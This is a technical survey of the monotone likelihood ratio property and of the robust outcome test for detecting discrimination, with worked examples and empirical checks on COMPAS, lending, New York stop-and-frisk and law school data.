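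A noisier test can also lower a group's average productivity. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro also survey, workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they apply. Employers respond less to a noisy test, so workers in that group gain less from investing and invest less. The other group then has a higher average and a wider spread of estimates, so the likelihood ratio changes direction in the lower tail, where this matters less. With the model's normal distributions, it changes direction at the average productivity that workers would have if nobody invested.

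In Phelps's model, employers pay each worker their estimated productivity, so two groups with equal average productivity get equal average pay, even if the test is noisier for one of them. Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, let pay be any strictly increasing function of the estimate, the same for both groups. They prove that two wage distributions are consistent with equal average productivity if and only if neither strictly dominates the other.

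If two groups have the same average productivity, neither group's wages can strictly dominate the other's. A higher wage always means a higher estimate of productivity, so if one group's wages strictly dominated, its estimates would too, and its average estimate would be higher. But average estimates equal average productivity, which is the same in both groups. Conversely, any pair of wage distributions in which neither dominates could arise even from two identical populations, if employers have different information about them.

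If two groups are equally productive on average and their wages satisfy the MLRP without being identical, employers must be paying them by different rules. Deb and Renou cite US figures for 2019 in which Black workers earned 91 percent as much as white workers at the 10th percentile, 76 percent at the median and 65 percent at the 95th. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages*, Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024) assume only that the lower-paid group is at least as productive on average, rather than equally productive. To make this more plausible, they compare Black workers who have two years of college with white workers in the same occupation who have only a high school degree, and find that the white workers' wages still dominate.

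Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret this as evidence of bias against Black workers, but their test cannot distinguish hostility from an employer's mistaken belief that Black workers are less productive. It also assumes that pay depends only on the employer's estimate of a worker's productivity, not on how certain that estimate is. Aigner and Cain had proposed that employers who dislike risk pay less to workers whose productivity is harder to predict, although they doubted that this could explain gaps of 10 to 30 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that if pay could depend on uncertainty, their model could fit any pair of wage distributions.

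The wage test works because wages take many values. Deb and Renou show that if researchers see only whether an employer invites an applicant to an interview, almost any pair of invitation rates is consistent with equal average productivity and a single threshold. This is a problem for hiring experiments.

### The same evidence about groups with different base rates

In Coate and Loury's model of hiring, the two groups differ only in their share of qualified workers. For a bank, the equivalent assumption is that the information it sees about people who will repay has the same distribution in both groups, and that the same is true for people who will default.

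Let s be the log of the likelihood ratio of an applicant's evidence, so that this evidence is e^s times as common among repayers as among defaulters. Let p_g be the base rate in group g, and write logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)). By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the applicant's risk are

t = s + logit(p_g).

Let h(s) be the density of s among defaulters. Among repayers the density is e^s·h(s), so in the whole group it is

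(1 − p_g)·h(s) + p_g·e^s·h(s).

Now replace s with t − logit(p_g). The term p_g·e^s becomes (1 − p_g)·e^t, so the density of the log-odds t in group g is

(1 − p_g)·(1 + e^t)·h(t − logit(p_g)).

Dividing one group's density by the other's cancels the factor 1 + e^t and leaves a constant times h(t − logit(p₁)) / h(t − logit(p₀)). The numerator and denominator are copies of the same curve, shifted by different amounts because the groups' base rates differ.

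Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, proves that shifted copies of a density h satisfy the MLRP for every pair of shifts if and only if h is log-concave, which means that the slope of log h never increases. Such a density has a single peak, and the normal, uniform and exponential densities are examples. To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the base rate p₁ is higher than p₀. The slope of the log ratio at t is the slope of log h at t − logit(p₁) minus its slope at t − logit(p₀). The first point is further left, where the slope is at least as high, so the ratio never falls. Conversely, if the slope of log h is higher at some point than at another point to its left, the ratio falls somewhere when the logits of the base rates differ by the distance between those points. It cannot fall everywhere, because the group with the higher base rate would then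 have lower risks.

Economists usually state this result for a signal that equals the truth plus independent noise. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that higher signals are then guaranteed to be better news exactly when the noise is log-concave. Here the strength of the evidence about a defaulter plays the role of the noise, and the base rate shifts it.

In the simplest case, the evidence is normally distributed among both repayers and defaulters, with the same standard deviation and with means δ standard deviations apart. Then h is normal, so the property holds for every pair of base rates. Pierson and colleagues' faster threshold test uses this model, and *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses it for hospital admission and mortality rates.

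The same evidence can explain different shares of the variance in outcomes when base rates differ. With δ = 1, it explains about 20 percent at a base rate of 0.5 but only 10 percent at a base rate of 0.1, and the property still holds. A lower explained share in a group with a base rate near 0 or 1 therefore does not imply that the property fails.

If δ differs between the groups, the property always fails. The formula for normal distributions gives the turning point, with the log-odds of the two base rates replacing the means and δ replacing the standard deviations. In the next table, group 0 has a base rate of 0.5 and a δ of 1 (an AUC of 0.76), and group 1 has a δ of 1.2 (an AUC of 0.80).

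| Base rate of group 1 | Risk at which the ratio turns | Share of group 0 beyond that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 4 percent above |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 21 percent above |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 percent on each side |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 21 percent below |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 4 percent below |

The test can wrongly indicate discrimination even when the threshold is below the turning point. Suppose group 1's base rate is 0.4 and the bank applies a threshold of 0.5 to both groups. It lends to 50 percent of group 0, of whom 69.1 percent repay, and to 35 percent of group 1, of whom 69.8 percent repay, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against group 1. The test is inconclusive if group 1's base rate is 0.3, because only 67 percent of its borrowers repay. It is also inconclusive if the base rate is 0.6, because the bank lends to 65 percent of group 1 and 76 percent of those borrowers repay.

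The property can also fail when the evidence is the same for both groups, if h has two peaks. Suppose the bank sees only whether each applicant has a good or a bad mark, and that 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters have a good one. In a group where 50 percent default, the risks are 0.2 and 0.8. In a group where 60 percent default, they are 0.27 and 0.86. In order of increasing risk, applicants therefore come from the first group, then the second, then the first, then the second. With a common threshold of 0.82, the bank lends to everyone in the first group, of whom 50 percent repay, and to 44 percent of the second, of whom 73 percent repay. The test indicates discrimination against the second group, although the bank applies the same threshold to both.

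Real evidence is less stark. If the strength of good marks and the strength of bad marks each followed a bell curve with the same spread, h would be log-concave only if the two centres were at most two standard deviations apart. Having many independent pieces of evidence makes h more likely to be log-concave, because their log likelihood ratios add, and a sum of independent variables with log-concave densities also has a log-concave density. The most likely cause of two peaks in h is a single decisive item, such as a past bankruptcy.

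Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, arrive at almost the same condition in a study of how people learn from each other's choices. In their model, one person acts on a prior belief and private evidence, and another person sees only the action. They prove that making both people more optimistic at the start always leaves the observer more optimistic after seeing the same action if and only if the log likelihood ratio of the evidence has a strictly log-concave density and no gaps in its range.

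Their theorem applies directly to lending, with a group's base rate as the prior belief, a loan as the action, and the success rate as the observer's final belief. If the condition fails, a group with a higher base rate can have a lower success rate under the same threshold. In their example, the evidence falls into two clusters, so that at a base rate of 0.5 the risks would be spread evenly over the ranges from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a bank lends to 74 percent of a group with a base rate of 0.80, and 97 percent of those borrowers repay. It lends to 85 percent of a group with a base rate of 0.85, and 95 percent of the borrowers repay.

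Zou also points out that the sum of two log-concave functions need not be log-concave, so merging different kinds of applicants can create a second peak. Merging can also break the MLRP. Suppose a bank has two branches. At the first, group B makes up 80 of the 100 applicants at risk 0.2 and 81 of the 90 at risk 0.5. At the second, it makes up 1 of the 10 applicants at risk 0.5 and 20 of the 100 at risk 0.8. B's share rises with risk at both branches, from 80 to 90 percent at the first and from 10 to 20 percent at the second, so the MLRP holds at each. When the branches are combined, B's share is 80 percent at risk 0.2, 82 percent at risk 0.5 and 20 percent at risk 0.8.

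### Earlier selection

Most pools of people have already been filtered in some way. For example, officers choose which drivers to stop before they choose whom to search, and some people never apply for a loan because they expect a refusal. If the filter lets through the same fraction of both groups at each level of risk, it multiplies both densities by the same factor at that level. The factor cancels in the ratio, so the filter doesn't affect the property, however strict it is.

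Filtering the two groups at different risk cutoffs can break the property. Between the cutoffs, the pool contains only members of the group with the lower cutoff. That group's share of the pool therefore starts at 100 percent, and the property holds only if the share never rises with risk above the higher cutoff. Groups that satisfied the property before the filter still satisfy it if the lower-risk group has the lower cutoff. If the higher-risk group has the lower cutoff, they no longer satisfy it unless the likelihood ratio is constant above the higher cutoff.

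Groups A and B show both possibilities. B has the higher base rate.

| Entry cutoffs | A's shares at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | B's shares at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 0.375, 0.625 | 0, 1.25, 3.13 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | infinite, 0.50, 1.25 |

Suppose that A and B are groups of drivers, risk is the chance of carrying contraband, and officers stop B's drivers on weaker suspicion, as in the second row. The officers then search every stopped driver with a risk of at least 0.5. They search all of the stopped A drivers and 80 percent of the stopped B drivers, and find contraband in 62 percent of the A searches and 69 percent of the B searches. The robust outcome test indicates that officers discriminate against A when they search. But they apply the same search threshold to both groups, and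 they treated B worse when deciding whom to stop. Here the property's failure at the bottom of the risk range does cause a false alarm, because a fifth of B's stopped drivers are in that range and lower B's search rate.

A common minimum credit score is a safer filter, at least if the evidence is the same for both groups. A given score means a lower risk in the group with the lower base rate, so a common minimum score gives that group the lower risk cutoff, which preserves the property. Zou's results lead to the same conclusion, because cutting off one end of a log-concave density leaves it log-concave.

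### Ignored information

The property can fail when a bank ignores useful information about one group, as in redlining. Whether an auditor would detect this failure depends on whose information they use to calculate risk.

Suppose two groups both have D's shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at risks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The bank uses all of the first group's records. For the second group, it ignores the records that distinguish applicants at 0.2 from those at 0.5, so it assigns all of them their average risk of 0.37. If the auditor uses the same limited information as the bank, the two distributions differ although the base rates are equal, so the property fails. If the auditor has the full records, the distributions are identical and the property holds. The bank's neglect then appears as a difference in thresholds, because with a cutoff of 0.5 on its own estimates, the bank lends to applicants at 0.5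 in the first group but refuses them in the second.

The robust outcome test detects this. The bank lends to 70 percent of the first group, of whom 63 percent repay, and to 30 percent of the second, of whom 80 percent repay. But the result depends on which records the bank ignores. If it cannot tell the second group's applicants at 0.5 from those at 0.8, it assigns them all a risk of 0.63. With a cutoff of 0.6, it lends to 70 percent of the second group and 30 percent of the first, and the test indicates discrimination against the first group. This is correct under Gaebler and Goel's definition, since applicants at 0.5 get loans only if they belong to the second group. With a cutoff of 0.7, the bank lends to nobody in the second group, so that group has no repayment rate and the test cannot be applied.

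If the base rates differ, an auditor who checks the property with the bank's own estimates may also fail to notice that the bank ignored much of the information about one group. Suppose the estimates follow beta distributions, the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the full records would explain 20 percent of the variance in outcomes in each group. The property would still hold if the bank ignored enough information about the group with the lower base rate that its estimates explained only 13 percent of the variance in that group. If that group's base rate were 0.45, the property would fail once the estimates explained less than 18 percent.

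## Measurements on real risk scores

An analyst who has a score for each person can check the property without assuming that risks follow a beta or normal distribution. Researchers have done this for loan applicants, defendants, pedestrians and law students. They judged the results by eye, although formal tests exist. They also had to use estimates in place of true risk.

### The likelihood ratio of COMPAS scores

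Camp divided the share of Black defendants who received each COMPAS score by the share of white defendants who received it, and found that the ratio rises with the score. The table uses ProPublica's published data to show how steadily it rises, and covers the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants in the sample ProPublica used for its regressions.

| Score | Black defendants | White defendants | Likelihood ratio, Black to white | Black share of the two groups |
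|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 605 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 2 | 346 | 321 | 0.71 | 52% |
| 3 | 298 | 238 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 4 | 337 | 243 | 0.92 | 58% |
| 5 | 323 | 200 | 1.07 | 62% |
| 6 | 318 | 160 | 1.32 | 67% |
| 7 | 343 | 113 | 2.01 | 75% |
| 8 | 301 | 96 | 2.08 | 76% |
| 9 | 317 | 77 | 2.73 | 80% |
| 10 | 227 | 50 | 3.01 | 82% |

The Black share rises at all nine steps, but some of the rises are too small to be sure of. Between scores of 7 and 8 it rises by only 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a true fall of several points.

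COMPAS has only ten scores, so the table is enough to check what Camp's theorem about error rates requires of the ratio. It isn't enough to check whether the ratio also rises with true risk, as Gaebler and Goel's theorem requires, because a judge who has read the whole file may assign different risks to two defendants who both score 7.

### What bands can hide

Most risk estimates take many values, so the analyst has to sort people into bands. Banding preserves the property because a band's likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the ratios inside it, and so lies between the lowest and the highest. If the ratio rises throughout, the averages must also rise from band to band. A fall between two bands that is too large to be chance therefore shows that the property fails.

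A steady rise in group 1's share from band to band doesn't prove that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. In the previous section's example, the log-odds of repayment are normal in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in group 1. The property fails because the ratio of group 1's density to group 0's falls until a risk of 0.24 and rises only after that. If the groups are the same size and the analyst sorts everyone into five equal bands, group 1's share is 40, 41, 46, 53 and 71 percent, which is a steady rise. With ten bands, the lowest three shares are 40.4, 38.8 and 40.0 percent, so the dip is visible.

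However, narrower bands contain fewer people. With 7,000 people in each band, or 70,000 in all, the dip from 40.4 to 38.8 percent would be only twice its standard error.

### Tests that compare bands with a monotone fit

To decide whether a dip is more than chance, the analyst can find the set of shares that never fall and lie closest to the observed ones. In the ten-band example, this fit replaces 40.4 and 38.8 with their average, 39.6, and leaves the other shares unchanged. The analyst then measures the distance between the observed shares and the fit, and rejects the property if chance would rarely produce a distance that large.

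Roosen and Hennessy developed a test of this type in *Testing for the Monotone Likelihood Ratio Assumption* (2003) because they could find no empirical test of whether the assumption was plausible in economics. Their version allows the two samples to be correlated. They applied it to 600 corn yields from experimental plots in Iowa, 60 at each of ten nitrogen fertiliser rates. Models of crop insurance assume that a higher yield is evidence that the farmer used more fertiliser, which requires the MLRP to hold between yields at different rates.

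Roosen and Hennessy sorted the yields into five bands and compared each nitrogen rate with the next higher one. At the 5 percent level, the test never rejected the hypothesis that more nitrogen shifts yields upwards in the MLRP sense. It rejected the opposite order in seven of the nine comparisons. These rejections make the first result much stronger evidence, because they show that the test had enough data to reject an ordering.

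Roosen and Hennessy had less data for their other application, in which groups of 15 people bid in ten rounds for a sandwich screened for bacteria. They tested whether posting the price after each round raised the next round's bids. In 16 of 18 comparisons between consecutive rounds, the test rejected neither order. Both orders can hold only if the two distributions are identical, so either the bids did not change or there were too few bidders to show a change. The other two comparisons each produced one rejection at the 10 percent level, which is no more than chance could produce in 36 tests (two per comparison). They nevertheless read these rejections as limited evidence that early prices influence newcomers.

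None of these data are risk scores, but the method would work the same way on risk scores, with two racial groups in place of two nitrogen rates.

### Tests of whether a curve is concave

*Nonparametric tests for and against likelihood ratio ordering in the two-sample problem* (Carolan and Tebbs, 2005) uses a curve that compares the two groups' shares on one side of every possible cutoff, so its test doesn't need bands.

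Suppose an analyst plots the share of group A above a cutoff on the horizontal axis and the share of group B above it on the vertical axis. As the cutoff falls from the highest risk to the lowest, the curve climbs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its slope at any point is B's density divided by A's at that cutoff, which is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio rises with risk, the curve flattens as the cutoff falls, so it is concave. For the groups A and B used throughout, the curve passes through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), and its three segments have slopes 2.5, 1 and 0.4.

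For C plotted against D, the curve passes through (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6). Its slopes are 1.33, 0.5 and 1.33, so it is not concave. The lowest concave curve that never goes below it runs straight from (0.3, 0.4) to (1, 1). At 0.7 on the horizontal axis, this line is at 0.74 and the original curve is at 0.60. The area between the two curves is 0.05. Carolan and Tebbs measure this kind of gap by its area or its greatest height, then multiply the result by a factor that grows with the sample sizes.

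Chance makes every sample curve a little jagged, so the gap is positive even if the property holds. Carolan and Tebbs set the critical value from the gaps that chance produces when the two groups have identical distributions, which they took to be the worst case. Beare and Moon (2014), in *Nonparametric tests of density ratio ordering*, proved that this is the worst case when the gap is measured by its area, but not when it is measured by its greatest height.

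The height fails as a test statistic when the likelihood ratio is constant and extreme at one end of the range. Suppose a stretch at that end holds 20 percent of one group and 0.1 percent of the other, and the samples are the same size. By Beare and Moon's formula, the greatest height that chance produces in this stretch is about 4.5 times as large as for identical groups. A more extreme stretch would produce a larger one still, so no critical value can protect against every such case. The area in the same stretch is less than a hundredth of what it would be for identical groups. Risk distributions can easily have ends where one group is scarce, so the area is the safer statistic for testing them.

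### Why failing to reject is not proof

The area test is conservative. Its critical value is based on the jaggedness that identical groups would produce, but groups with a strictly rising likelihood ratio produce much less. In large samples, a test at the 5 percent level therefore almost never rejects the property for such groups.

Beare and Shi (2015), in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, explain why this is a disadvantage. If the test hardly ever rejects a curve that is concave everywhere, it will also hardly ever reject a very similar curve that sags slightly. Beare and Moon had found rejection rates of practically zero in samples as large as 500, even for some pairs of distributions whose ratio is constant over wide stretches.

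Beare and Shi's remedy is to estimate from the data where the ratio appears constant and to calculate the critical value from those stretches only. This lowers the critical value, so the test detects violations more often. In their simulations, the improvement can be very large in moderately sized samples.

In very large samples, a formal test can reject the property because of a dip that may be too small to change any conclusion about discrimination. With 100,000 people in each band and a group share of about 10 percent, for example, a fall of half a percentage point from one band to the next would be nearly four standard errors. Gaebler and Goel write that they would not expect the property to hold exactly in any real dataset. They find it more useful to ask how large the departures are and whether they occur at the risk levels where decisions are made.

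*Multiple testing of a function's monotonicity* (2026) treats each step between neighbouring points, such as deciles, as a separate hypothesis. Applied to a group's share by risk decile, this method would show which of the nine steps go the wrong way, which a single reject-or-not test can't do. It also controls the chance of any false rejection. An analyst who tested nine independent steps at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple tests would have up to a 37 percent chance of at least one false rejection.

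Some methods assume the property, so they cannot check it. For example, Jauch, Barrientos and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture representations for likelihood ratio ordered distributions*, developed a Bayesian test that decides only whether the distributions are equal or satisfy the MLRP. The test cannot detect a ratio that changes direction.

However, their method rests on the useful fact that the ratio is monotone if and only if one distribution is a mixture of versions of the other with one end cut off. For example, we can get group B's distribution by drawing 40 percent of its members from all of A, 30 percent from A's applicants with a risk of 0.5 or more, and 30 percent from A's applicants with a risk of 0.8. We can't get C from D this way, because 40 percent of C's members have a risk of 0.2 and only 30 percent of D's do. We would have to draw 133 percent of C from the whole of D and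 then subtract people.

### Gaebler and Goel's four checks

Gaebler and Goel estimated risks for four kinds of decision and plotted each group's share by risk decile. For each kind of decision, they compared Black with white people and Hispanic with white people. The table lists the data and models, which they describe in their supporting information.

| Decision and outcome | People whose risks they plotted | People whose outcomes the model learned from | AUC | Where predictions match outcomes |
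|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from an online lender; repayment | 130,000 applicants in August 2021 | 260,000 borrowers, January 2019 to July 2021 | 0.73 | Across the range |
| Bail in Broward County; no new arrest within two years | 11,000 defendants who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014 | The same defendants | 0.68 | Across the range |
| Police searches in New York; weapon found | 1.1 million people stopped in 2011 and 2012 | 800,000 people frisked from 2008 to 2010, with a fifth held back for evaluation | 0.79 | Below a risk of 9 percent, although somewhat too high for white people |
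| Law school admission; passing the bar exam | 23,000 students who entered law school in 1991 | The same students | 0.79 | Across the range for Black and Hispanic students, above 90 percent for white students |

The models for loans and police searches are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules. The lender's model uses traditional credit data and other information, and the police model uses 33 facts that officers recorded before deciding whether to frisk someone, such as the time, the place and the reason for the stop. For bail, Gaebler and Goel converted the raw COMPAS score into a probability. For law school, they used a logistic regression on admission test scores, college grades, socioeconomic status, gender and race.

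In all eight comparisons, the group's share generally rises or generally falls across the deciles. Gaebler and Goel conclude that the property holds approximately. They write that violations are visible in the plot, but they don't list the deciles where the curves turn or apply a formal test. Bootstrapped confidence intervals, which show how much the shares would vary from sample to sample, are visible only in the bail data. In the other three datasets they are too narrow to see, so any visible dip there is unlikely to be sampling error.

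The risks of pedestrians stopped in New York satisfy the property, but in an unexpected direction. Stopped White pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon than stopped Black pedestrians. Gaebler and Goel think this probably reflects discrimination in the stops, with officers stopping Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. A group's place in the order depends on which people are in the data.

The two COMPAS checks measure risk differently. Camp used the ten-point score, which is on the same scale for everyone. Gaebler and Goel converted scores to risks by fitting the relation between score and rearrest separately by race, which stretches or shifts each group's scores by a different amount. If the score predicted rearrest better for one group, the conversion would spread out that group's risks more, and the likelihood ratio of the risks could change direction even though the ratio of the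 original scores only rises. Both ratios are close to monotone, which is reassuring.

These four checks measure the likelihood ratio directly, as a group's share of the people at each level of risk. But they use estimated risks, which can be wrong in several ways.

### Outcomes that no one observes

The lending model learned only from people who got loans, and the police model only from people whom officers frisked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may misrepresent a model's true performance, and may overstate it in the cases that matter most.

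Suppose that a model gives every applicant in a band a 70 percent chance of repaying. The lender accepted 60 percent of these applicants in one group and 90 percent in another, and in each group 70 percent of those accepted repaid. The model looks perfectly calibrated for both groups. But if we know nothing about the refused applicants, the true repayment rate in the band could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percent for the first group and from 63 to 73 percent for the second.

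If 50 percent of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true rates are 62 and 68 percent. People the analyst puts in the same band then have different risks depending on their group. The plot therefore shows the group's share at each score, but not at each risk.

The usual solution is to assume that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. Liu and colleagues show that under this assumption the observed data are enough to determine how well algorithms can trade off accuracy and fairness. The assumption fails if the loan officer saw something that is not in the records, which is also when the robust outcome test is most useful.

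A further complication in the online lender's data is that the model learned from people who borrowed between 2019 and July 2021, but Gaebler and Goel used it on people who applied in August 2021. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses this combination of a changed population and selected outcomes, and gives assumptions under which an analyst can estimate a model's average error in the new population without any outcomes from it.

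An analyst who doubts such assumptions can report a range instead. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of tail risks (average losses in the worst cases) that the observed outcomes allow. It also ranks the missing outcomes by how much learning each one would narrow the range for its cost, so a lender could see which additional applicants would be most useful to accept as an experiment. This paper and the other two concern a model's errors and losses. No one appears to have calculated a similar range for the likelihood ratio between two groups, although the same reasoning would apply.

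The law school data have a different gap, because they include only enrolled students, while admission officers choose among all applicants. If schools admitted Black and Hispanic students with lower predicted chances of passing the bar than white students, that selection alone would raise the Black and Hispanic share of the enrolled students with the lowest predicted chances. Enrolled students can therefore satisfy the property when applicants do not.

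### Race inferred from names and places

The online lender did not record race. Gaebler and Goel estimated each person's most likely race from surname and location using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method, and kept those labelled Black, Hispanic or white.

Random mistakes in this step do little harm. Suppose that a fraction e of the people labelled Black are white, and a fraction d of the people labelled white are Black, and that neither kind of mistake depends on risk. If the true likelihood ratio at some risk is L, the measured ratio is

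((1 − e)·L + e) / (d·L + 1 − d).

The measured ratio rises with L as long as e + d is less than 1, so it changes direction at the same scores as the true ratio. The mistakes only flatten the curve. With e at 10 percent and d at 5 percent, true ratios of 0.4 and 2.5 become 0.47 and 2.19.

Errors in labelling race can hide a failure of the property if they depend on risk. Black applicants with good credit may be more likely to live in mostly white neighbourhoods, where the method is more likely to label them white. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants at each of three repayment chances, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and that 400, 300 and 320 of them are Black. The Black share falls and then rises, so the property fails. If the method labels 10 percent of the Black applicants white in the lower two bands and 25 percent in the top band, the analyst counts 360, 270 and 240, and the property appears to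 hold because the measured share falls throughout. The other three datasets record race directly, so this problem affects only the lending check.

### Information that the model lacks

A researcher's model usually uses less information than the decision maker had. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that theirs did, and call their estimates approximate.

The difference can matter even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the records put half of each group at a repayment chance of 0.4 and half at 0.6. The two groups have identical distributions, so the check succeeds. But the loan officer also interviews the applicants from one group who are at 0.6, and learns that half of them have a chance of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The officer then places 75 percent of that group at 0.4 and 25 percent at 0.8.

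The officer applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone and lends to 25 percent of the group with interviews, of whom 80 percent repay, and to 50 percent of the other group, of whom 60 percent repay. The robust outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against the group with interviews, and the auditor could not have detected this error from the records.

This is less likely in the lending data, where the model used the company's own underwriting information, than in the New York data, where an officer sees far more of a pedestrian than a form's 33 entries can record. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that officers may interpret one group's behaviour more accurately than another's, which the form would not show.

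### Thresholds in thin tails

A plot by decile shows ten averages, but some decisions concern only a few people at one end of the range. In the New York data, the model's predictions are reliable for risks below 9 percent, which covers about 99 percent of stops. The estimates are least reliable for the highest-risk stops, where a search is easiest to justify. The model also overstates risk somewhat for white pedestrians, which may explain part of the rise in the white share across deciles.

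A plot of the ratio by decile can mislead even when the risk estimates are perfect. Suppose the log-odds of repayment are normal in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0, and mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.1 in group 1. The density ratio of group 1 to group 0 falls until log-odds of 2.4, a repayment probability of 0.92, and then rises. Only 0.9 percent of group 0 and 0.4 percent of group 1 are above this point. With equal-sized groups, the ratio is 0.61 in the ninth decile and 0.54 in the tenth, so the plot shows a steady fall and not the rise.

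A bank that lent to ordinary applicants would never notice the failure. But a bank that reserved its best rate for people with a risk of at least 0.924 would give it to 0.6 percent of group 0 and 0.3 percent of group 1, and the recipients in group 1 would repay very slightly more often. Given enough data, the robust outcome test would indicate discrimination against group 1 even though the bank applies the same threshold to both groups. An analyst should therefore check the ratio near and above the threshold, using narrower bands if the data allow.

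### Credit scores that are noisier for some groups

The four checks found no large departure from the property. Research on whether scores are equally informative gives more reason to doubt that the property holds, although most of it measures how well scores predict rather than the likelihood ratio between groups.

In a 2021 working paper, *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups. The main cause is that these groups' credit files contain less information, for instance because they are short. A model that used the files better or took account of group membership would not solve the problem. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

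This is evidence against the property, but it matters where the property likely fails. In these data, the group that is harder to judge also has the lower repayment rate, so the ratio probably changes direction among applicants with low chances of repaying.

Suppose that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would repay. The evidence is normally distributed as in the previous section, with the averages for repayers and defaulters 1.2 standard deviations apart in the first group and 1 apart in the second. The likelihood ratio then changes direction at a repayment chance of 39 percent, so the monotone property fails. Less than 1 percent of the first group and about 3 percent of the second are below that point. Almost any lender would refuse them, so this failure would be unlikely to mislead the robust outcome test.

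In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with traditional methods and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to get a lower estimated risk from the machine learning model. A more accurate model spreads out the estimates, and it can do so by different amounts in different groups. The study compares how the two models classify people and does not test whether the likelihood ratio between groups is monotone. But it implies that checking this property with an older model does not establish it for a newer one.

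### Genetic scores across ancestries

Polygenic scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or disease. Most participants in the studies used to build these scores have European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. Alicia Martin and colleagues compared the scores' accuracy across 17 traits in their 2019 paper *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*. Accuracy was about half as high for people of East Asian ancestry as for people of European ancestry, and less than a quarter as high for people of African ancestry.

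This measures informativeness, and the gap is far larger than any reported for credit. If a disease is equally common in two ancestry groups, a calibrated score that is more informative for one of them can't satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property.

Suppose that 10 percent of each group will develop a disease, and that a risk score has an AUC of 0.71 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. If doctors offer screening to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 20 percent, they will offer it to 9.8 percent of the first group and 1.5 percent of the second. Among those people, 28 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second will develop the disease. Although the disease is equally common in both groups, doctors offer screening to the first at more than six times the rate of the second, because the score is worse at identifying the second group's high-risk members.

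### Boys and girls on school tests

In *Gender Similarities Characterize Math Performance* (2008), Janet Hyde and colleagues analysed mathematics tests that US states gave to millions of pupils. Boys and girls had almost the same average scores, but boys were over-represented at both the top and the bottom, and the variance of their scores was between 1.11 and 1.21 times that of girls'.

If scores are normal, the averages are equal and boys' variance is 1.15 times girls', the ratio of boys to girls falls until the average score and rises after it. Boys are 25 percent more common than girls above the girls' 95th percentile and below the girls' 5th percentile, while girls are more common in the middle. The property therefore fails at the centre of the distribution, where most pupils are.

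Hyde and colleagues also counted pupils in the upper tail. Among Minnesota 11th graders above the 99th percentile, white pupils included about two boys for every girl, while Asian American pupils included slightly more girls than boys. The researchers did not measure the ratio at every score, and the variances imply that it changes direction at the average only if the distributions are roughly normal.

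Although a test score is not a risk, an auditor of a school that selects on one can make the same mistake as with the employer's test in the previous section. If the school set the pass mark one standard deviation of the girls' scores below the average, it would promote 82 percent of boys and 84 percent of girls, and the promoted boys would have the higher average score.

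## Simulations of decisions when the property fails

The risk distributions that researchers have measured satisfy the MLRP only approximately, so the theorem about the robust outcome test doesn't strictly apply to them. Gaebler and Goel ran simulations to see how often the test gives the wrong answer on such distributions. In a simulation, the researcher sets the thresholds and so, unlike an auditor of a real bank or police force, knows whether the decision maker discriminates.

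### The threshold sweep

Gaebler and Goel started from the risks they had estimated for loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. For each dataset they compared Black with white people, and Hispanic with white people, in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold for each of the two groups. The candidates are the percentiles of a distribution in which Black, Hispanic and white people have equal weight, so the largest group does not determine the scale.
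2. Select everyone whose estimated risk is above their group's threshold, and give each person the outcome with a probability equal to that risk.
3. Calculate each group's decision rate and success rate.
4. Apply the robust outcome test and the standard outcome test, and compare each result with the thresholds chosen in step 1.

Leaving out the 0th and 100th percentiles gives 99 candidate thresholds for each group and 9,801 pairs. The two thresholds are equal in 99 of these pairs, so those pairs involve no discrimination. For step 2, Gaebler and Goel directly calculated the mean risk of the people selected, which equals the success rate in an unlimited sample, instead of drawing people at random.

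In the Black-white comparisons, the robust outcome test was virtually always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal, which is the right result. When the thresholds differed, it often detected discrimination and nearly always identified the right group. The Hispanic-white comparisons showed the same pattern. Gaebler and Goel show the results as coloured maps and don't report how many pairs produced an error, so an exact error rate isn't available.

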